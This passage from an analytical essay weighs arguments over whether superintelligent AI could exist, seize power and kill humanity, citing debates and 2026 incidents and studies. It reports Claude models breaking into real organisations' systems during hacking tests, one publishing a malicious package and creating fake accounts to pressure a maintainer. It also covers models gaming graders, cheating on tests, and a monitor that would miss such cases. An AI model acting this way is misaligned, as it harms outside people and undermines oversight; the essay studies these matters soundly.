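Alexander also holds Pinker's forecasts against him. In 2022 both men took part in an email debate about whether larger language models would keep improving. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that Pinker and three others were, on the whole, more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3 could not reliably give the number of trophies on a table after someone put down two and then added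 another. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes, but GPT-4 added two and one correctly. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models failed to infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. These misses are a good reason to distrust Pinker's next forecast, but they don't show that intelligence is a single quantity.

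Alexander's more substantial evidence is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. Alexander cites studies that find something similar in rats, primates and birds. He reports the same pattern across generations of AI. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in the extra skills.

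When AI skills improve together across model generations, the correlation is weaker evidence of a single underlying ability than it seems. Among children aged four to sixteen, vocabulary and foot size correlate strongly because both increase with age, although neither causes the other. Similarly, OpenAI built GPT-6 with far more computing power than GPT-2 and years of better engineering, which could raise many separate skills at once. Whether there is a single underlying ability hardly matters to the question of danger, because if a wide range of skills rises whenever a developer spends more, the developer ends up with a system that is better at nearly everything either way.

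Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he sees no compelling argument that it will do so at any particular height, including "just before the AI reaches human level". This doesn't prove that machines will surpass humans, because a quantity can rise for ever and stay below a limit, as the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1. But anyone who expects AI to level off just below human ability has to explain why the limit on machines would fall at the level that evolution happened to reach in humans.

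### How much of Pinker's case survives

The extinction argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, though Pinker is right that none exists. If one decathlete beats another in all ten events, the first is better however the events are weighted. MIRI uses a definition of superintelligence that works the same way, capacity by capacity, and does not require omniscience.

He is also right that every mechanism has weaknesses, but this is less reassuring than he suggests. An AI could be hopeless at many tasks and still beat people in a conflict if nobody could exploit its weaknesses. But a single critical weakness, such as an inability to keep a power station running, might be enough to save humanity. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that awards points to both men, Robbins (2026) rightly asks Alexander, "Smarter at what?" Only evidence about particular abilities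 can show which weaknesses will last.

Pinker's claim about observation and experiment holds up best. Alexander's trend shows models improving at tasks, but it gives no reason to think that thought can replace experiment. MIRI answers that a fast thinker would need fewer tests, but it would still need some. This limits how quickly a machine can learn, though not how much it could eventually learn, since humans also learn by experiment and have learned a great deal. A system would also have to get control of laboratories, robots or human assistants before it could discover much that is new about the physical world.

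### Impossible or only far off?

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech who has studied information technology for four decades, comes closest to calling superintelligence impossible. *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), a summary from the Internet Governance Project, which he directs, lists the fallacies he finds in stories of AI doom. They include anthropomorphism and the idea, which he considers fundamentally flawed, that a machine could have a general intelligence like human cognition. Mueller told Georgia Tech that computer scientists "often aren't good judges" of what a technology will do to society and politics.

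Intelligibberish's *A Georgia Tech Researcher Says AI Apocalypse Fears Are Misplaced* gives more of Mueller's reasoning. He argues that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, and that existing systems act on users' prompts without goals of their own. The lack of a definition makes forecasts about AGI vague, but it can't show that nobody will build a dangerous machine, just as biologists' disagreement over what a species is doesn't show that there are no lions. The claim that AI only responds to prompts is out of date. Millions of software developers now use agents, programs in which a language model carries out a long series of steps by itself, and by the summer of 2026 such systems had broken out of their test environments. Mueller also argues that a machine in a data centre would depend on people to build its robots and power supplies. This argument is better, but it concerns how much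 power the machine would have, not whether it could exist.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Cal Newport writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it can exist. Despite his title, he does not say it is impossible, so his position differs from Mueller's. If it can exist, he writes, it is many key innovations away, because enlarging language models "won't be nearly enough". AI companies reply that their models will make the innovations themselves. Newport calls this a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s and that lets them discuss science fiction without engaging with the technical details.

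One of Newport's readers went further and tried to prove in a comment that superintelligence is impossible. The argument relies on a mathematical theorem that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. The reader concluded that no machine could both avoid all mistakes and outdo humans on every problem, because people would sometimes have to help it. But nobody has shown that human minds escape the same limit, and a machine could answer more questions than any person can while still leaving infinitely many unanswered. The reader accepted that a machine might make fewer mistakes than humans in most or all fields but preferred to call it "artificial general intelligence", a change of name that would not make it any safer.

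Pinker also has doubts about the predicted dates. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay of 23 November that also separates AI safety from AI doom, Pinker (2026) noted that the most likely year in *AI 2027* was then about six weeks away, and that its authors' median dates were somewhat later. A missed date would count against the forecast, but not against the reasons for thinking that superintelligence is possible.

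### Intelligence is not the same as power

Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", according to *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026). People who fear an AI takeover often reason similarly, but expect the machine to win. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor dispute the step from intelligence to winning. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

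Narayanan and Kapoor sound like Mueller when they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", but they accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They object to the word "intelligence" and replace it with "capability", which is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, and "power", which is the ability to modify one's environment. Humans today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but can change the climate of a planet, because they have inherited knowledge and tools that their ancestors lacked. On this view, humans gained their power through technology, and AI is one more technology that adds to it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare an AI with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

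They admit that chess is an exception. A human paired with a chess engine can hardly do better than play the engine's moves, because chess rewards fast calculation. They think few important tasks are like this. Where people need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

Growing capability may give AI systems more power, and powerful systems may then escape human control. People who fear superintelligence, such as Yudkowsky, doubt that anybody can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by keeping the system from gaining power. Computer security already has a rule for this, called least privilege, which gives each program or person only the access the task requires. For example,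 a program that reads hospital records to look for infections cannot take money from the hospital's bank account if nobody has connected it to the account.

Narayanan discussed his view with the journalist Ezra Klein in October 2026, in an episode of The Ezra Klein Show called *Intelligence Isn't Power*. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that in another interview he seemed to describe a near future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. This is a difficulty for his view, because a company run that way would have a human in charge on paper while a machine determined what it did. The machine would not have to seize power, because people would have handed it over to get better decisions.

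Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to prevent this, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This reasoning works for AI that fails often and visibly, but much less well for AI whose advice is nearly always better than the executive's. They write that requiring a human to approve every decision tends to turn the human into a rubber stamp, or else loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. These could catch an ordinary malfunction, but a system trying to pass its audits would be harder to catch.

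Their essay also leaves out military AI, which they say involves secret capabilities and needs its own deeper analysis. This is reasonable in an essay about the economy, but it leaves a large gap on the question of decisive power, because governments want fast machines most in their armies, and a loss of control would matter most there.

### The record of 2026

Claims about capability are easier to test than claims about power, and 2026 produced much evidence about capability. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a reasoning test that puts players in small, unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so they have to discover the rules by trial and error. Humans could solve all of the environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent.

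In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on the test, a result that ARC Prize verified and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and on the standard setup Astra scored 70.3 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. In September a reader had already used the test to argue against Newport, saying that models had gone from 2 per cent to a complete solution within the year, which was a slight overstatement at the time.

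The result weakens Pinker's argument in one respect, because players of these games learn by observation and experiment, which he considered the bottleneck. But the experiments take place inside a computer, where a failed attempt takes very little time or money. The difference between 70.3 and 100 per cent also fits his view of a mechanism that works well in some conditions and worse in others.

Mathematics provides stronger evidence, because the problems were not invented as tests and the best humans had failed to solve them. By early October, as Alexander mentioned in his letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee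 of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), criticized OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work the proof used.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post of December 2026 by the user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI and humans had resolved 32 of the top hundred in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Djbinder found no support for the suggestion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching long enough. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

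Human ability is therefore not a ceiling for AI in mathematics. Anyone who expects such a ceiling in other fields has to explain how they differ, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer an explanation. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can make any number of attempts and keep the one that works. The chess program AlphaZero could improve in a similar way by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated driving and data collection, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on a road can kill someone.

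They also describe a program the company Epic made to warn hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The program was therefore relying partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. Computer checks would not have revealed this unless someone had thought to ask when the information became available.

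### AI that speeds up AI research

Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In that process, AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. He took the possibility seriously but said he was not very worried about it, because he thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

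The best evidence on this came on 5 November, when METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. On 10 November the company said in a securities filing that it had met its own policy threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

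This is a serious problem for Newport, who had dismissed self-improvement as a rhetorical crutch two months earlier. He can still reply that AI is speeding up work on language models, and that language models are the wrong approach to building superintelligence. But then he needs to explain why AI would speed up research on language models and not on other approaches.

METR's figure does not show that runaway progress has begun. Suppose one generation of models takes twelve months to develop and AI assistance cuts the next to six. If every later generation also takes six months, progress stays at twice its original speed. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before it, the waiting times are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, which never add up to more than 24 months. A real developer would run into chip shortages or slow experiments long before the end of that series. Comparing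 an earlier period with a later one cannot distinguish the two patterns. The estimate is also about well-specified tasks, and Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work.

### What the record leaves open

The evidence against a capability ceiling is now strong, and predicting that superintelligence is far off is much riskier than it was a year ago. But this doesn't show how much an AI could do against human opposition. Zvi (2026) wrote in November, in *AI #195*, that superintelligent AI researchers, or even systems capable of overthrowing governments, might or might not arrive within a year if trends continue. METR's estimate is relevant to the forecast about superintelligent AI researchers. To overthrow a government, a system would need soldiers, weapons, or the obedience of officials, and proofs and benchmark scores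 don't measure its ability to get them.

The usual argument that it would be slow comes from the history of other technologies. Electricity didn't clearly raise productivity until about forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, though it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* made a similar point about power, arguing that a company with the best model on its servers would still face significant friction in getting an army, a government or a business to use it.

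*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. The history of electricity is also mostly a history of people changing their habits. That makes it more useful for judging takeovers that depend on people's cooperation, like the one in *AI 2027*, than for judging an attack over computer networks, which would not have to wait for anyone to adopt anything. Newport himself expects "cyber mayhem" if AI companies continue as they are.

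Causing damage is still different from taking control, and Mueller's point about data centres has some merit here. A reader of Newport's post imagined a malevolent superintelligence shutting down electricity, water and telecommunications, after which most people would starve within months. The machine would shut down too, unless it had its own power supply and robots to maintain it. A system that planned ahead would have a reason to wait until people had built both.

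Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions come closer to testing power than a mathematics problem does. On forecasting, they argue that chance determines much of the outcome and that good forecasters are already near the limit. Alexander lists forecasting among the skills that have improved with each generation of models, but scores can keep rising towards the human limit without passing it.

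They complain that persuasion experiments test only small sacrifices. In one study the largest was donating a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any persuasion from an AI. But even if they are right about persuasion, the danger would remain, because the person paid to mix the proteins in Yudkowsky's example might believe it was an ordinary laboratory job and see no conflict with their own interests.

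## What does the behaviour of today's AI systems show?

Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, so evidence about how one would behave must come from weaker systems. In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, argued that Yudkowsky and Soares have no such evidence and hold a theory that nothing could refute. Eight months later, AI companies began to report that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. Both sides can explain these incidents, but follow-up experiments make some explanations more plausible than others.

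### The charge that nothing could refute the theory

Barnett and colleagues want a theory of how training shapes AI systems that also makes predictions about systems already in use. They call a theory that predicts only what future machines will do "functionally unfalsifiable". They say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual unfriendly superintelligence as proof.

They think the theory does suggest one prediction about existing systems, and that this prediction has failed. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and developers keep giving the systems new tools. If training gave these systems alien goals, people should be catching some of them plotting to kill everyone, but this rarely if ever happens. Barnett and colleagues add that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without any breakthrough in alignment, as OpenAI released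 them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept that their theory predicts constant plotting by weak systems. A system too weak to win a conflict gains nothing by starting one, and an ordinary chatbot hardly plans ahead. But the theory's defenders should then be able to say what it does predict for weak systems.

The online supplement to their book lists six kinds of misbehaviour that they say are just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. These include blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human, since people blackmail and cheat, and Hitler was a person. They also point out that such behaviour is rare.

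Whether the drives are alien or human matters less than this exchange suggests. One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a single superintelligent human would be dangerous too, simply because that person would want different things from everyone else. Another replied that this is a new argument, since Yudkowsky and Soares do rely on alien goals. That is a fair point about the book, but it doesn't make the new argument less worrying.

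In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, SE Gyges also complains that believers in inevitable doom have never said what would prove them wrong. Gyges thinks two developments should have changed their minds: powerful AI turned out to need too much electricity to emerge unnoticed in somebody's basement, and language models turned out to grasp human values fairly easily. The first counts against older stories of a sudden leap by a small project, though a large company could still build a dangerous system. The second counts for less, because Yudkowsky and Soares mainly doubt that a system that understands human values will pursue them.

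### Why friendliness is weak evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares call a language model a noisy source of evidence about its own motives. Developers train a chatbot repeatedly until it says it is friendly, so this claim is "just not very much evidence about its internal state". They add that many goals could lead a system to act nicely in some situations, and that most of those goals would turn out badly if the system became powerful and pursued them hard.

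Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, and most conceivable motives for sharing cookies may not be generous. But nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

The example works because people know that hardly any coworkers have ever poisoned an office, so the suspicion starts out extremely improbable and the cookies don't need to refute it. Nobody has a comparable record for machines smarter than humans. The coworker also didn't go through thousands of rounds of correction that ended only when cookies appeared. Still, the example exposes a weakness in the reply, because counting possible goals doesn't give a probability unless training picks among them at random. Gyges compares this reasoning to the creationist argument that working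 proteins could never arise because so many more proteins don't work.

A defender on the forum argued instead that some dangerous behaviour will not appear until systems are very capable, so arguments about it have to be logical rather than empirical. If a person can already think of a way for a system to deceive its trainers, a smarter system might think of it too. The defender also complained that when researchers demonstrate bad behaviour, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial. If critics always do this, their own view is as hard to refute as the one they attack.

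Not every successful prediction supports the theory either. Some people credit MIRI with predicting that AI systems would exploit flaws in their training, but another forum reader traced the observation to a paper from 1998, before MIRI existed. The researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles near its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap. So when a coding assistant cheats on its tests, it does what specialists on all sides already expected.

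### Claude models in real computer systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company found a fourth case in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no others of similar severity.

All four happened in the same kind of exercise. A model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is usual in such tests, and the instructions did not say which systems were off limits.

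In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that check new software. The model then used one firm's leaked credentials to get into a live database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

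Anthropic at first accepted that reasoning and considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It withdrew this judgement in September after a series of experiments. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the task, and the copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its steps.

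The researchers also replayed the task from just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the network was real. The model then said the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at roughly 45 per cent. It stopped using the original route only when told outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

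Reminders had a similarly short-lived effect. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when researchers restated the limits of the task immediately before its next step, but 40 per cent of the time when it had completed three steps of work since the reminder.

An unreleased research model behaved somewhat better. After losing access to its assigned target, it tested whether the internet around it was real, wrongly decided that the internet was a replica, and attacked outside systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. This may have been luck, because in replays from that moment it backed off within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time. But when researchers changed the instructions to let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns of losing the target in every replay.

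Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos gives an ordinary explanation in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He had described an earlier breach by an OpenAI test agent as more about containment than about the attacker, and he draws the same lessons from Anthropic's. A properly isolated test network would have kept all of this from reaching a real organisation. Giving the models clear limits and permission to quit also helped. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

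Better isolation would have prevented the damage, but the experiments show that it would not have changed how Mythos 5 responded to evidence that it was doing damage. The model worked around one obstacle after another and did not treat possible harm to strangers as a reason to stop, which resembles what MIRI expects of systems that can finish long projects. This behaviour was reckless rather than hostile. The extinction argument does not depend on hostility, but it does need a system whose aims extend far beyond one assigned exercise, and these incidents provide no example of that.

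The same assessment gives some evidence that developers can correct the fault. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Adding more alignment exercises to training also reduced biased reasoning on a test that was not part of the training. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which this time was true.

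Anthropic had not found signs of misalignment this serious in its checks before release. Its live monitors would have caught such behaviour, but one kind of monitor that reviews behaviour afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. A company can repair a monitor once it knows about a flaw, but notkilleveryoneists worry about the flaws it discovers too late.

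### What the model said and what it did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July, though this time the testers had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended limits that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

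The institute's researchers then replayed this run without an internet connection. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers edited the summary to include facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They either let the model continue or asked it directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

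After about four such edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. When the researchers let it continue, it attacked anyway in every sample they observed, even with sixteen edits. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Depending on the model, it had considered the harm at all in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack.

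The mistakes also all favoured the same conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model were merely bad at weighing evidence, some of its errors should have made the maintainer seem more real.

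One explanation is that developers have trained models thoroughly to answer questions about right and wrong, but less thoroughly to act on the answers forty hours into a difficult job. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest something like this, though they say that testing it would require details of how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, developers know roughly what training to add. But Mythos 5 could identify the right answer without that answer controlling what it did, so it also resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's cube-making machine, which could pass an ethics exam.

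The replays are limited because users normally put rules in their instructions rather than in a summary of earlier work, and because a model that correctly suspects a simulation does no harm by attacking. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it too often suspected it was in a simulation. They still recommend counting bad behaviour in simulations as evidence, partly because some models also claim to be in a simulation when people use them for real work.

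Good results are also hard to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all, but this is less reassuring because its reasoning showed more awareness that somebody might be testing its alignment. In April, the institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, looked for signs that four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. That counts against the idea that present models secretly work to keep people from controlling AI, as long as the models did not recognise the test.

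### Systems that work for the grader

Different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. Developers usually score a model's outputs with an automatic program called a grader, so a model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that has the goal they intended.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained a model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, to give it false beliefs about what the grader wants, then observed whether its behaviour changed. They used documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions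 as a test.

Changing only the beliefs about the grader would not have been enough. A helpful model that learned that graders like a certain style of code might infer that users like it too. The researchers therefore set the grader against somebody else. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards behaviour *f* while the developer prefers the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. If *R* is the rate at which a copy does *f*, the measure is

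*R*(grader wants *f*, developer does not) − *R*(developer wants *f*, grader does not).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. To check the measure, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, a model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing and the leadership prefers honesty. If it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing, it broke the promise 9 per cent of the time. For an early version,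 the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend, though its strength varied, in trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use in code. In a separate experiment, training a smaller OpenAI model to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

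This is the best support so far for the claim that friendly behaviour is noisy evidence. A model that kept its promises 91 per cent of the time would look honest to most testers, yet the same late version mostly broke them when it believed that something else would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues also warn that the usual remedy, penalising bad actions, may fail because such a model may only update its view of what graders reward. And if it seeks approval only as a means to something else, it has no reason to keep doing so once graders can no longer affect it.

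The results also have an unalarming interpretation. The study deliberately left out OpenAI's safety training, which is meant to change models like these, to see what the rest of training does. The tests also mainly covered programming, where the pressure to satisfy an automatic grader is strongest. A tendency to pursue good marks is still far from a drive to control the world, and developers who can measure that tendency can try to reduce it.

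### Results that would separate the two readings

Repeating the reward-seeking experiment on released models would be especially informative. If safety training brought the difference close to zero, and it stayed there as companies increased the rest of training, the tendency would look like an ordinary defect that safety training can fix. If the difference kept growing despite safety training, or disappeared only on the kinds of task that developers had trained against, there would be much more support for the theory that training produces the wrong goals.

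Which view the security incidents support depends on whether the fixes carry over to new situations. Anthropic now tests for the specific conduct it found. If its next models also stay within limits in long scientific or business projects unlike a hacking exercise, and do so when they show no sign of suspecting a test, Barnett and colleagues would have strong evidence that releasing models, observing them and patching problems still works. If each fix worked only where developers had looked, and new models gave new justifications for overstepping limits elsewhere, the incidents would look more like early signs of what Yudkowsky expects.

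Evidence about models' aims would matter even more. All the models in these incidents were pursuing tasks that people had given them. A model that repeatedly worked, across unrelated tasks, towards an outcome nobody had assigned would be much closer to the system described in the extinction argument.

### How far the reply protects the theory

Defenders of the theory reply that weak systems provide little evidence about strong ones. If they applied this reply only to good behaviour, no test could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this when they treat blackmail and cheating as what their theory predicts but friendliness as noise. If bad behaviour makes a theory more probable, its absence must make the theory less probable. Otherwise, one could know in advance that the evidence would favour the theory.

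The two effects need not be equal. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50 per cent chance of being true, and puts the chance of seeing reckless behaviour in advanced agents at 90 per cent if it is true and 60 per cent if it is false. Seeing the behaviour raises the theory's probability to 60 per cent, while not seeing it would have lowered it to 20 per cent. With these invented numbers, the events of 2026 modestly support the theory, whereas a year without reckless behaviour would have been strong evidence against it. A polite chatbot is almost no evidence either way, because both sides expect politeness from a system trained to be polite.

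So the reply is right about everyday friendliness, but it doesn't apply to experiments like Højmark and colleagues', where good and bad motives have different consequences. Researchers can also look for hidden motives in a model's internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into text, and at 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated, the translation indicated that it was real. The tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive, but better tools of this kind could provide evidence for or against the theory.

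Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there will be a sharp line between systems too weak to resist correction and systems too strong to correct. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which can't take over the world, and expect AI systems to pass through the same middle ground. The 2026 incidents partly support this view, since the models were capable enough to do real damage but people could still stop, study and retrain them. However, nobody can test in this middle ground whether a system that behaves well will still do so once it could take over.

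The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore too broad. Experiments can test whether training produces unintended aims, whether long tasks make systems reckless and whether repairs carry over. They can't directly test the final step to human extinction, and MIRI's estimate of more than 90 per cent also depends on confidence in that step. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer much of the charge by saying now which results from the next few generations of models would lower that figure, and by how much. Barnett and colleagues could likewise say which results would lower their confidence in patching, since they wrote before any of these models had broken into a real company.

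## If AI systems took over, would everyone die?

Some of the people most afraid of an AI takeover don't expect it to kill everyone. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes wrote in a post that "doomers" like himself object to AI killing all humans partly because they are human and don't want to be murdered. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied in the comments that the arguments for literally everyone dying after a takeover are weak. He put the chance of that below 50 per cent, but saw a substantial chance of at least a billion deaths.

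Greenblatt gave his fuller argument in 2025, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that on average it would kill about half of the people then alive. He counts people as dead if an AI rewires them into very different people without their consent. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if AIs held all the power and had no reason to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industry, but they disagree about whether the AIs would have such a reason.

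### What it would cost to spare people

An AI that wants to spread through space as fast as possible loses a little by protecting humans. It might have to delay boiling the oceans, for example, until it had built shelters and moved people into them. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies would move permanently out of reach during the delay. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, so the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually control.

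Christiano gave a similar estimate, between a billionth and a trillionth, in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year. People willingly spend far more on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

A very slight concern for humans might therefore be enough to stop an AI from killing them through industrial growth. Christiano thinks training could easily produce that much concern. He expects AI systems to have many messy preferences, as humans do. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and he estimates that they would give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting weaker creatures. AI systems also learn from human writing, and developers reward them for appearing kind.

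An AI without any such concern might still spare people as part of a bargain. It might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. According to *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors*, it might also spare its makers to show other civilisations that it is stable and restrained. A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties never communicate but each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. In Christiano's example, a civilisation simulates AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and rewards the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had just conquered the Earth couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation, so it would have a reason to spare humans, since doing so would take few of its resources and might earn the reward.

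Greenblatt relies more on these bargains than on kindness. In a later comment under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at about 35 per cent, and the chance that trade would provide an incentive at 75 per cent, if the AIs take acausal trade seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome. A critic in the same thread replied that other trading partners might prefer humans stored as data, which an AI could trade more widely. Nobody has any evidence about what distant civilisations want, so the 75 per cent is little more than a guess.

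### Why a small price might not be enough

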